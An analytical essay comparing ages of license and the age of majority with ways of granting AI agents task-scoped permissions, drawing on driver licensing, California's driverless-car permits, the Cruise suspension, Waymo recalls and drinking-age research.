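# Ages of License and the Age of Majority as a Model for Granting AI Agents Permissions by Task

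## General adulthood, separate licenses and the question for AI agents

The age of majority is the age at which a person gains the general legal status of an adult. A person below it is a minor, and parents or a guardian make most of the minor's important decisions. At majority, which most countries set at eighteen, a person gains many legal powers at once, such as signing a lease, making a will, consenting to surgery and choosing where to live. An age of license is the minimum age at which a person may receive permission for one specific activity, such as driving a car or buying beer. "License" here means permission of any kind, with or without a document. An age of license can be lower than, higher than or the same as the age of majority.

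An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or sending orders, toward a goal someone has set. Whoever puts one to work has a similar choice between authorizing it for one task at a time and authorizing it for everything at once. Lawmakers have faced a version of that choice for centuries, because people mature at different speeds and in some respects before others, and their solutions have been debated long enough for some evidence to accumulate.

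### A default with exceptions

Three countries with the same age of majority disagree about much else:

| | United States (most states) | Switzerland | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of majority | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Driving a car | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Buying beer | 21 | 16 | 18 |
| Voting in national elections | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Sitting in the lower house of the legislature | 25 | 18 | 21 |

Pasquier (2026), in *What is the Drinking Age for AI Agents?*, compares the Swiss and American ages for beer and driving, which run in opposite orders. The Swiss may buy beer at 16 and drive at 18, while Americans may drive at 16 and buy beer at 21. If these ages measured only maturity, one of the two countries would have to be badly misjudging how mature teenagers are.

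In *When Does a Juvenile Become an Adult?*, Cohen et al. (2016) call the American age of majority a "default" that applies unless a legislature or court has set a higher or lower age for a particular purpose. For instance, parents' duty to support a child ends at eighteen, but their health insurance must cover the child until twenty-six.

A 1974 legal question in Florida shows that the default and the exceptions are separate laws, and that a person can get past one and still face the other. Florida law removed the "disability of nonage" from married minors, so they could manage their own property, make contracts, sue, and do anything else an adult could. Another statute barred anyone under eighteen from getting a driver's license without first completing a driver education course. A municipal judge in Lakeland asked the state's attorney general whether marriage lifted that requirement too.

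Writing for the attorney general in opinion 74-139, *Disability of nonage*, Harris (1974) answered no. His reasoning depends on how a legislature words a restriction. Florida's supreme court had already held that marriage did not let a minor vote (1930) or let a girl work for a seller of alcohol (1954) before twenty-one, the age named in both restrictions. A 1965 case concerned a law with different wording. A father sued under the Wrongful Death of Minors Act over his married daughter, who had died at twenty. The act applied to "minors", and the court rejected his claim because her marriage had already ended her minority.

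Harris drew a test from these cases, which is whether the restriction depends on the person being a minor or whether the legislature could have picked any age. The driver education statute named eighteen when the age of majority was still twenty-one. It had therefore never burdened minors as a class, and the state could have required the course for every applicant, including adults. So the married minor had to take the course.

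An attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, but the distinction is useful. A rule tied to status lapses when the status changes, while a rule tied to an age or a course of training applies until the person meets that requirement. Some legal systems combine status and age. Todres (2012) reports in *Maturity* that the voting age in the Dominican Republic is eighteen, but married people may vote at any age.

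### One age or many

Legal scholars disagree about whether to keep a default age of majority. In *Adulthood in Law and Culture*, Hamilton (2016) proposes abolishing it and writing a separate rule for each context. She argues that young people now grow into adulthood gradually and reliably acquire different capacities at different stages, so any single age will come too late for some purposes and too early for others. In her view, a liberal state owes people the rights they have become able to exercise, and fails in that duty when it withholds one because of an unrelated weakness. She adds that lawmakers have already made so many exceptions that the general age is a poor guide to what a person can do, and that making them has not overburdened legislatures. Hamilton makes the same case in *Rethinking the Age of Majority* (2024).

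Hamilton's method, applied to single activities, would give the same teenager one permission and take away another. *Democratic Inclusion, Cognitive Development, and the Age of Electoral Majority* (Hamilton, 2012) concludes that the voting age should be lowered, because by mid-adolescence people have the mental competence for unhurried decisions such as casting a ballot. Some critics of voting at sixteen fear that the other age limits of adulthood would then fall too. On driving, *Road Rules and Rights* (Hamilton, 2012) stresses the harm to public health from licensing teenagers, and *Liberty Without Capacity* (Hamilton, 2014) is subtitled "Why States Should Ban Adolescent Driving".

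Scott (2000), in *The Legal Construction of Adolescence*, defends the simple division into children and adults. She grants that it is crude, because it ignores differences between individuals and treats many competent seventeen-year-olds as children, but argues that for most purposes waiting does little harm. Few adolescents urgently need to sign a contract, and while they wait they keep their parents' support and the state's protection. Having authority over a child also gives parents more reason to keep meeting their obligations. A single age lets others, such as a landlord or a doctor, tell at once whether a person has the legal capacity to agree. Setting a separate age for each activity would bring more uncertainty and error, and someone would have to decide the right level of maturity for a great many tasks. Judging each young person separately would be the most expensive option.

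Scott's evidence for that last point comes from American abortion law. Under the Supreme Court decisions then in force, a state that required parental consent for a minor's abortion had to let her go before a judge instead and show that she was mature enough to decide alone. If the judge found her immature, the question became whether an abortion without her parents' involvement was in her best interest. About 1,300 minors petitioned the Massachusetts courts between 1981 and 1983. Judges found ninety percent of them mature and still authorized the abortion for all but one of the others, who went to a neighboring state. A Utah court refused a seventeen-year-old it described as a good student, partly because she had asked friends for advice rather than her family or church. The hearings caused delay and expense, and in Scott's reading the outcome often depended on what the judge thought of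 abortion.

This is strong evidence against individual hearings under a vague standard. It is much weaker against Hamilton's proposal to set rules by context, because a voting age of sixteen is as easy to apply at a polling station as one of eighteen. Scott doesn't want one age for everything either. She approves of the gap between the driving and drinking ages, and of making some divorced parents pay for college after a child turns eighteen. In criminal justice, she thinks the division between children and adults fails and adolescents need their own category. The two scholars differ mainly over where the burden of proof lies. Scott keeps the general age and looks for a purpose behind each exception, while Hamilton has no general age to fall back on and needs a separate justification for every permission. Hamilton's reply about the burden of context-specific rules is also incomplete, because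 it concerns lawmakers, and much of the confusion Scott expects would fall on the people who deal with the young person.

Todres objects to exceptions that lawmakers make one at a time without looking at the others. He compares political participation, economic independence, legal responsibility, control over one's own body and family life, and finds that young people often acquire duties before rights. A thirteen-year-old can be tried as an adult but must wait five more years to vote. When he wrote, Maryland and North Carolina made exceptions to their marriage ages for pregnant girls, though few people would consider pregnancy at fifteen a sign of maturity. Todres accepts that fixed age limits make the law clear and spare courts many individual claims, some of which they would decide out of bias. He does not ask for identical ages, but he wants legislators to consider each age alongside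 the rest, and suggests that the law could prepare young people for their rights in graduated steps. His objection applies to any system of separate permissions, because such inconsistencies are likely when nobody oversees the whole system.

### What a legal age is for

Some of the inconsistency makes sense because the ages serve different purposes. The chapter *The Legal Regulation of Adolescence* attributes the variation mostly to differences in policy goals and secondarily to differences in maturity. Many of the same mental capacities are relevant to both driving and drinking, yet the minimum ages for them in American law are five years apart.

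One purpose of an age threshold is to use age as a proxy for competence, which is harder to observe. Nelkin, in *What Should the Voting Age Be?*, defends age as a proxy for a broad set of cognitive and motivational capacities, and suggests sixteen for voting. Munn, in *Capacity Testing as a Means for Increasing Political Inclusion*, thinks age is a poor proxy because it excludes some competent people, and considers testing capacity directly. An age threshold can also remain in use after the original reason for it is gone. The common-law age of majority, twenty-one, apparently began as the age at which most medieval men could carry armor, and most American states kept it until the early 1970s.

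A legal age can also protect other people, such as those who share the road with new drivers and never agreed to the risk, or it can protect the young person. Protecting the young person sometimes means lowering the age. Many American states let minors consent on their own to treatment for drug abuse or sexually transmitted disease, out of worry that a teenager who has to tell a parent first will stay away from the doctor. As Scott points out, nobody supposes that teenagers are especially wise about these matters.

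Finally, an age is easy to enforce, because a shop assistant can quickly check a date of birth but cannot readily assess a stranger's judgment. These purposes often conflict, and Scott finds parental authority and political bargaining mixed in with them, so readers can seldom tell from the age in a statute which of these the legislature had in mind.

### Agents, permissions and blanket grants

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defines AI agents as systems that sense their surroundings and act on them with some independence, use tools when needed to reach a goal, and adjust as conditions change. The law firm Baker McKenzie's guide *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) quotes this definition and gives as examples an agent that answers customer complaints and issues refunds on its own, and one that schedules job interviews and evaluates the candidates.

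In computer science, an "agent" is a tool that adds to a person's capacity, but in law, as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains, an agent extends the legal personality of a principal, the person or organization the agent acts for. Both meanings are relevant when software logs in to a website for its user. An article in the JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the user's access rights then pass to the software, but only as far as the delegated task requires.

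A permission is what an agent is authorized to do, as distinct from a capability, which is what it is able to do. A refund agent might be able to pay out ten thousand dollars but have permission to pay out only fifty. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) similarly treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, and they define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. The scope of a permission is the set of actions, data, sums and places it covers, such as refunds of up to fifty dollars on orders from the past month in one country.

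A blanket grant is one authorization that covers every task an agent can attempt. An agent that runs under its user's own account, with all the user's files and passwords, has something close to one. A blanket grant goes further than the age of majority, its obvious legal parallel, because a nineteen-year-old American is legally an adult but still cannot buy beer or sit in Congress.

Scott's argument from cost is weaker for software. Since the 1970s, computer security has had an ideal of "least privilege", which means that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could issue an employee a new set for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that a computer can read, so a program can work out the necessary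 permissions when it assigns the work. The paper adds that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however sophisticated it becomes. This is true as long as the agent cannot reach the same resource another way, such as with a password in a file it can open.

Two of Scott's difficulties remain even when licenses are easy to issue. Someone still has to decide what each task should require. Outsiders also lose a clear signal, because a customer cannot check what a refund agent is permitted to do the way a bartender can check a birth date.

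Agents also change in ways that people do not. A person who has passed an age threshold stays past it, but an agent that met a standard in March may be a different system by June. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what can change after someone grants a permission, including the model, its instructions, its tools, its memory and the other agents it delegates to. A change in the agent's surroundings can also make a permission unsuitable, even if the agent stays the same. Employers rely on professional duty, career prospects and the threat of penalties to keep people in line between checks. The paper argues that none of these works on software as it does on people, which makes a fixed permission riskier for an agent than for an employee.

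### Earlier comparisons between agents and minors

Pasquier runs the San Francisco office of Swissnex, a Swiss network for research and innovation abroad. In her May 2026 essay, she reports that engineers at AI conferences talk about agents as if they were raising children. In their comparison, you first watch the child constantly in the sandbox, then walk it to the end of the block, later let it go to a neighbor's house until five o'clock, and one day allow a sleepover. Pasquier asks who decides when an agent is ready, or as she puts it, who sets the drinking age and what the driving test looks like. She thinks engineers should answer this together with psychologists, philosophers and social scientists. The evidence is thin, because she is paraphrasing talk she has heard "a couple of times", but it shows that people who build agents were already making the comparison.

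The engineers' story fits the essay's legal examples less well than Pasquier suggests. The child in the story earns general trust that applies to any outing, whereas a driving test measures only driving, and passing it doesn't give a person the right to buy beer. Some agent designs are closer to the driving test than to the story. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), for example, an agent holds autonomy separately for each skill.

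Writers on legal personhood for AI have instead applied the comparison to general status. If a state gave an AI system legal personality, the system might count as a minor for its first eighteen years, with its developer in the place of a parent. Under New York law, the developer might then owe it the equivalent of food and shelter, presumably electricity and computing power, and putting it to work might be child labor. Whether the system counted as a minor would also affect who pays for damage it causes. In *Nolechek v. Gesuale*, a New York case, a father had let his sixteen-year-old son ride a motorcycle without a license, and the son died when he hit a steel cable. The court held that parents have a duty to protect third parties from a child's careless use of a dangerous instrument, at least when they know of the use and can control it. On that reasoning, a developer in a parent's position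 would find it hard to shift the blame onto the system.

All of this depends on a legal personality that agents do not have. The JOLT Digest article notes that agency law has long treated programs as instruments of the people who use them. Age in years would also be a useless measure for a product that its maker may replace within a year. The motorcycle case is still instructive even though agents are not legal persons, because the father's duty came from his knowledge and control of what his son was riding, and companies that deploy agents often have similar knowledge and control.

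### Four questions about any permission

The same questions can be put to a state that licenses teenagers and to a company that authorizes agents.

- What does the threshold measure? It may be skill at the task itself, or a proxy such as age or a score on some other test, or the harm that a mistake would do to other people.
- Who applies it? A legislature, an examiner, a parent and the seller of the product have different information, and some of them gain from a yes.
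- How does the permission end? An adult does not go back to being a minor, but a state can suspend a driver's license. For an agent it also matters whether an update to the system cancels the permission or leaves it standing.
- What happened once the permission was in use? The people who set a threshold nearly always have a reason for it, and the record of crashes, errors or turnout may or may not bear them out.

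## Driving: staged licenses for people and permits for driverless cars

Lawmakers divide permission to drive into steps more than they do for most activities. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses teenagers and also issues permits for the driverless cars that share the roads with them. A driverless car loosely fits the definition of an AI agent, since it steers and brakes toward a destination that a passenger has chosen, and its permission covers a single task.

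### Three stages for a teenager

Under graduated licensing, a beginner drives first with supervision, then alone with restrictions, and finally without them. All fifty American states and the District of Columbia adopted such laws between 1996 and 2011 (National Institutes of Health, *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes*, 2011).

According to the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, a teenager can apply for an instruction permit at fifteen and a half. She has to complete a driver education program and pass a knowledge test and a vision test, and a parent or guardian has to sign the application and accept financial responsibility for her. She cannot use the permit until she starts lessons on the road with an instructor, who validates it.

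She can get a license at sixteen if she has held the permit for six months and finished her lessons. She also needs at least fifty hours of practice, ten of them at night, beside a licensed driver who is at least twenty-five and sits close enough to take control. Then she takes a driving test.

Her license is marked "provisional." During the first twelve months she may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. She may not carry passengers under twenty unless a parent, a guardian or another licensed driver of at least twenty-five is in the car, and she may not drive for pay. The handbook allows exceptions for medical needs, school, work and family, each with a signed note from the relevant doctor, principal, employer or parent. A parent can cancel the license by filing a form.

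The provisional status ends at eighteen, the age of majority, and the DMV lifts the restrictions without testing the driver again. Someone who first applies as an adult must still get an instruction permit, do some practice with a licensed driver and pass the same tests, but does not need the driver education, the six-month wait or the fifty hours of practice, and has no limits on night driving or passengers. The law here uses age as a proxy for experience, though age is a poor proxy when the person has never driven.

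### Fewer deaths at sixteen, more at eighteen

Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds have the highest crash rates of any drivers, according to Masten's *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems* (2011). *Stronger teen graduated driver licensing program show mixed results* (2011) reports that more than 23,000 drivers and 14,000 passengers aged sixteen to nineteen died on American roads from 2000 to 2008.

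Most research credits graduated licensing with saving lives among the youngest drivers. Three NIH-funded studies found that the laws cut fatal crash rates among sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds by 8 to 14 percent, with the largest reductions in states that also had other restrictions on young drivers. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared state laws between 1996 and 2007, rating their strength on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety scale from poor to good. It used quarterly counts of drivers in fatal crashes and controlled for the rate among drivers aged thirty to fifty-nine, to avoid attributing the effects of safer cars or changes in traffic to the laws. Fatal crash rates among drivers aged fifteen to seventeen were 30 percent lower under laws rated good, and 11 percent lower under laws rated fair, than under laws rated poor.

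These figures stop at seventeen, when most of the restrictions are still in force. A study by Masten, Foss and Marshall, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in September 2011, followed drivers up to nineteen. Under stronger programs, which restricted both night driving and passengers, the incidence of fatal crashes was 26 percent lower among sixteen-year-old drivers and 12 percent higher among eighteen-year-olds, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*.

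A 12 percent increase in fatal crashes among eighteen-year-old drivers can offset much of a 26 percent decrease among sixteen-year-olds, because more people drive at eighteen. If a state would otherwise have 100 fatal crashes a year with sixteen-year-old drivers and 200 with eighteen-year-olds, the program would prevent 26 crashes among the sixteen-year-olds and add 24 among the eighteen-year-olds.

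The rise in crashes at eighteen has at least two plausible explanations. Some teenagers may avoid the longer, stricter process by waiting until it no longer applies to them, then start driving alone with less practice than a sixteen-year-old must have. Others may complete every stage but reach eighteen with little experience of the conditions that were restricted, such as driving at midnight with friends in the car. Crash counts by age can't separate the two explanations because they don't show when each driver got a license or how much that driver had practiced. The state could address waiting by applying the stages to beginners of all ages, but to address missing experience it would have to let restricted drivers practice at night and with passengers before the limits end.

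All of this research is at least fifteen years old, and cars and phones have changed since, so the effects may be larger or smaller today. The pattern is still a warning for anyone who designs staged permissions, because a restriction can reduce accidents while it lasts simply by keeping the learner away from the hardest situations. The safety record from the restricted stage is therefore weak evidence of what will happen afterwards.

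### Three permits for a driverless car

California's current rules for driverless cars date from April 28, 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver in the car, then without one, before it can apply to offer a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Unlike a seventeen-year-old, it cannot skip the early stages by waiting. The table shows the requirements for ordinary cars that can drive without anyone at the wheel.

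| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the driver's seat | Trained test driver | None required | None required |
| Miles on public roads beforehand | None | 50,000 with a test driver | 50,000 without a driver |
| Fares from the public | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not forbidden by these rules |
| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | Until suspended, revoked or surrendered |

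For the first permit, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to have tested its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the roads where it wants to test them. The manufacturer must also show that it could pay five million dollars in damages. The human in the driver's seat needs three years with a valid license, no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash in which someone was hurt, and ten years without a conviction for drunk driving. The driver must also complete the manufacturer's training program, which includes defensive driving, and hold a test operator's permit from the DMV. At this stage the state relies on the driver to make up for the software's mistakes, much as it relies on the adult beside a learner.

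To remove that driver, the manufacturer has to report all of the previous year's collisions, hard-braking events, and failures that stopped the system from driving reliably. It also needs staff who can help remotely and a communication link to each car. Police and firefighters must be able to reach those staff within thirty seconds, and the manufacturer must order its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request.

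All three permits require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. For deployment, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a recorder that keeps sensor data from at least the thirty seconds before any collision. Heavy trucks need 500,000 test miles at each phase.

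The DMV learns about a teenager's driving from a road test, but it learns about a driverless car mostly from documents that the manufacturer writes and signs under penalty of perjury. Fifty thousand miles of driving provide more evidence than any driving test, but the manufacturer, which wants the permit, collects that evidence itself.

### Roads, speeds, weather and changes

A full driver's license lets a person drive on any public road in any weather. A permit for a driverless car applies only within an "operational design domain", meaning the conditions in which the system is designed to work. When applying for the permit, the manufacturer proposes these conditions, including the areas, types of road, speeds, weather and hours. The manufacturer also has to explain how the car will detect weather it can't handle and then stop safely.

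The manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside those conditions. A teenager with a provisional license can physically drive at midnight, and whether she does depends on her, her parents and the police. A limit built into the car seems much stronger, but it depends on the software detecting that conditions have changed. The edge of a map is easy to detect, while a flooded lane or a road crew's cones are harder.

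Once the DMV has approved a deployment, the manufacturer must apply again before it does any of the following:

- change the level of automation, for instance from a system that needs a person ready to take over to one that does not
- operate on a new type of road
- raise the maximum speed by more than fifteen miles per hour above the approved figure
- operate in a different geographic area
- remove a restriction, such as one on weather
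- add a different make or model of vehicle
- change the approved days or hours.

For an ordinary car, each such application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles. The list does not include a new version of the software, even though the software drives the car.

A manufacturer has to state the software version in each car it registers for testing, and the DMV can ask for the version number after an incident. The DMV can also suspend a permit immediately if the cars have autonomous functions that the manufacturer did not disclose in its application. But the manufacturer can change how a disclosed function behaves, such as how closely a car follows a cyclist, across its whole fleet without a new application.

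The California DMV requires manufacturers to update their systems when safety or a change in traffic law calls for it. If someone else owns or leases the car, the manufacturer must not let it drive itself until it has the latest validated update. Freezing the approved version would leave known faults in cars on the road. The DMV instead accepts the risk that an update introduces a fault that nobody outside the company has looked for.

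### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, held all three kinds of permit in 2023. The DMV had allowed it 300 driverless cars in San Francisco, but by August had cut that number in half after one of them struck a fire truck, according to *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) by NACS, a convenience-store trade association.

According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), a car unconnected to Cruise hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk near Fifth and Market Streets at about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, and she fell into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and traveled about twenty feet at up to seven miles per hour before it stopped again.

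Cruise staff met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol the following day and showed them video from the car's cameras that ended at the first stop. According to the order, nobody from Cruise mentioned the second movement, and the DMV learned of it only from another government agency. The DMV received the full video on October 13.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation, because one had pulled over with a person underneath, which suggested that they might not respond properly to other incidents involving pedestrians. It also said Cruise had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* for the driverless testing permit also cites the omission, which it says made it harder for the department to judge the cars' safety. These orders give only the DMV's account and took effect before any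 hearing. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, but the suspension would have stayed in force in the meantime.

Cruise kept its third permit, for testing with a safety driver, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The DMV had in effect sent the company back to the first stage. It set no date for restoring the other permits, and Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems to get them back.

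The DMV treated one car's behavior as evidence about all of Cruise's cars. That was reasonable, because cars with the same software and sensors would probably have done the same thing in the same place. By contrast, when a new driver causes a crash, the state does not suspend every other driver who went to the same school. The second ground, honesty, is closer to ordinary licensing, where it also matters. It is the more troubling ground for permissions in general, because a regulator that relies on the permit holder for information can be slow to discover that the information is incomplete.

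The 2026 rules give the DMV more ways to learn of problems. Manufacturers must send it a copy of any safety defect report on the day they file it with the federal regulator. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

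### Recalling a fleet

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety at the federal level, while states license drivers. This division is awkward for a driverless car, because the driver is software in the vehicle and its faults are vehicle defects. If the software drives badly, the manufacturer may have to issue a recall, as it would for a faulty airbag, though it can send the repair as a wireless software update.

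In May 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled the driving system in 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a flooded lane it might not be able to cross would sometimes slow down without stopping, and could then drive into the water. Waymo owned all the affected cars, so it could identify them from its own records of their software.

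Waymo had given every one of those cars a temporary fix by April 20, eleven days before the date of its report, according to a notice from NHTSA (2026). The fix tightened the weather limits on where the cars could operate and updated their maps while the final repair was still in development. This narrowed the cars' permission in practice without making the software able to handle floods. A company can make such a change within days. If another kind of agent handles certain requests badly, its operator can likewise stop it from taking those requests while engineers work on the cause.

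An earlier recall changed how the cars drive. Waymo's software had sometimes prioritized getting out of other vehicles' way over staying stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists twelve police citations for this between September 25 and November 14, 2025. Waymo updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. The same update also made other improvements to the cars' behavior.

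Freeways have been harder to fix. In June 2026 Waymo recalled over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). CBS News reported that some had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

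In November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The DMV said that three of the company's cars had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car slowing traffic. Days later Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from the closed-lane problem.

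The number of cars is uncertain. The Machine Record cites a report of 3,871 vehicles, while Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, gives 4,488 and counts eleven entries into closed lanes. Both sources report that Waymo did not yet have a final remedy for the closed lanes. It is also unclear whether the June and November problems had the same cause, but the June recall did not end the trouble with closed freeways.

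The freeway ban was more precise than the Cruise suspension because Waymo lost only one type of road and could keep driving elsewhere. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, hours, area or types of road, or require a person back in the car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The manufacturer regains the permissions it lost by submitting data that show it has corrected the problem. A regulator that could only impose a full suspension might have waited longer to act, or might have taken thousands of cars off streets where they were driving acceptably.

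### One permit for every copy

Each human driver has to qualify for a license separately, but a deployment permit covers every copy of the software that the manufacturer puts in an approved vehicle. Each new car starts with whatever the software has already learned, and with the same faults.

This makes evidence easy to collect. Fifty hours of practice at an average of thirty miles per hour comes to 1,500 miles, and every teenager has to drive them herself. A manufacturer can divide its 50,000 miles among many cars, which would be about thirteen miles each in a fleet the size of the one Waymo recalled in May.

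It also means that 50,000 miles are unlikely to reveal rare faults. A dangerous error that happens on average once in a million miles has about a 5 percent chance of appearing in 50,000 miles. If 3,791 cars then each drive 100 miles a day, the error will happen about every two and a half days. A perfect record over 50,000 miles would justify 95 percent confidence only that an error occurs less often than once in about 16,700 miles. That assumes the miles resemble the driving that follows, which is doubtful for rare events such as floods.

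The mileage rule is therefore better understood as a minimum amount of experience than as proof of safety. The DMV gets some of the missing evidence from the safety case and from monitoring after deployment. Both matter more for software than for a teenage driver because the same software can drive many cars, so a mistake that is rare for one car can happen often across a fleet.

Copies also make a safety record harder to interpret. Twelve school-bus citations in seven weeks would be an appalling record for one person, but might amount to very few per mile across a large fleet. The rate per mile is the fairer measure of how well the software drives, because the fleet covers far more miles than any person. The total still matters for the safety of children getting off buses, and it grows with the fleet even if the software gets no worse. That alone could justify limiting the number of cars,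 as the DMV did with Cruise in August 2023.

Shared software makes mistakes easier to correct. Waymo changed its cars' behavior around school buses in less than two weeks, and no state could retrain thousands of teenagers that quickly. A person who learns from a near miss also can't pass the lesson directly to everyone else on the road. But a software update can spread a new error just as fast, and if every car in a fleet runs the same version, there are no unaffected cars to keep driving while engineers fix it. Releasing an update to a few cars first would reduce that danger but leave the old fault in the others for longer.

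The comparison between the permit and a driver's license is weakest in how the permit treats software updates. A woman who earned her license at sixteen is recognizably the same driver at seventeen, but the 50,000 miles in a manufacturer's application may come from software that the manufacturer has since replaced several times.

Basing the rules for updates on what each update changes would be more workable than requiring 25,000 new test miles every time. Under that requirement, Waymo's cars would have had to stay parked or keep driving toward flooded lanes while the company completed the miles. A change that only adds restrictions, like Waymo's tighter weather limits, could instead go to every car at once. A change to the driving itself could go first to a small group of cars, with a report to the DMV on how they performed. Regulators would still have to rely on the company to sort its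 updates correctly, and one release can contain several kinds of change, as the school-bus software did.

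## Alcohol and handguns: licenses withheld from adults until 21

Americans can usually drive at 16 and become legal adults at 18, but they must be 21 to buy beer, or a handgun from a licensed dealer. At 18 they can already sign a lease, join the army and be sent to an adult prison. Lawmakers therefore can't justify the two later limits by saying that buyers aged 18 to 20 are children, and need a reason specific to alcohol or to handguns.

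### Highway money and the drinking age

When states lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in the early 1970s, about thirty of them also lowered their drinking ages. Researchers then reported more crashes among young drivers, and some states raised the age again. By the early 1980s neighboring states had different drinking ages, so some teenagers drove across a state line to drink and then drove home.

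Congress wanted the same drinking age in every state, but the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition in 1933, had left the states most of the power over alcohol. So under the National Minimum Drinking Age Act of 1984, a state that let people under 21 buy alcohol or possess it in public would lose 5 percent of certain federal highway funds in the first year and 10 percent after that. The act did not cover drinking in private, and many states still let parents give alcohol to their own children.

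South Dakota, which allowed nineteen-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled against the state 7–2, without deciding whether Congress could have set a drinking age directly. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that Congress may attach conditions to its grants if they are clear, promote the general welfare, relate to a federal interest and do not require anything unconstitutional. The federal interest was safe travel between states, and he considered losing 5 percent of highway funds mild encouragement rather than coercion. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

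Justice O'Connor dissented because she thought the condition had too little to do with highways. It stopped twenty-year-olds from drinking even when they had no plans to drive, and it did nothing about older drunk drivers, who were most of the problem. Her description is accurate, but a broad limit can be easier to enforce than a precise one. A shop assistant can refuse to sell beer to a twenty-year-old, while the police can catch a drunk driver only once she is on the road.

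### Deaths around the twenty-first birthday

The best-known evidence on the drinking age comes from *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, by the economists Carpenter and Dobkin (2009). It uses regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just below a threshold with people just above it. People a month short of 21 are nearly the same, on average, as people a month past it, except that the older group can buy alcohol legally. Carpenter and Dobkin plotted death rates by age, fitted a trend on each side of the twenty-first birthday and measured the gap between the two trends at that birthday.

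The death rate jumped by about 9 percent at 21, mainly because of car crashes, suicides and deaths directly related to alcohol. In survey data, the number of days people drank rose by 21 percent at that age. Many people were already drinking before 21, so the rise came more from existing drinkers drinking more often than from people starting to drink.

In their textbook *Mastering 'Metrics*, Angrist and Pischke (2014) reanalyzed the deaths and estimated about 7.7 to 9.8 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people at age 21, compared with an average of about 95. In the simplest version of the analysis, car crashes account for 4.5 of the 7.7 extra deaths and suicides for 1.8. Deaths also spiked sharply on and just after the twenty-first birthday, with no similar spike at 20 or 22, so birthday parties in general do not explain the increase.

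This is good evidence that legal access to alcohol kills some people at 21. But federal law also lets people buy handguns from dealers starting at 21, so guns could account for part of the rise in suicides, though hardly for the rise in car crashes. The method counts deaths by the age of the person who died. If a newly legal drinker kills a forty-year-old pedestrian, that death does not add to the jump at 21, so the estimate leaves out much of the harm to other people.

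The study is much weaker evidence about what the drinking age should be. A threshold at 19 or 23 might produce its own jump in deaths, partly because people tend to overdo a new freedom whenever they get it. If so, a higher age could postpone some deaths instead of preventing them, much as strict licensing programs were associated with fewer fatal crashes at sixteen and more at eighteen. Death rates also can't be used to decide how much weight to give the pleasure that most young adults get from drinking without hurting anyone.

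Comparing places before and after a change in the law better addresses the question a legislature faces. In *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health* (2011), Carpenter and Dobkin used changes that states made in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate that a drinking age of 18 instead of 21 raised nighttime traffic deaths among people aged 18 to 20 by about 17 percent. In *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009), Miron and Tetelbaum found that the benefit came mostly from states that had raised their drinking ages before Congress acted. They found little lasting effect in states that raised theirs under federal pressure. Perhaps the early states had stronger public support, enforced the limit more strictly, or were already doing more about drunk driving.

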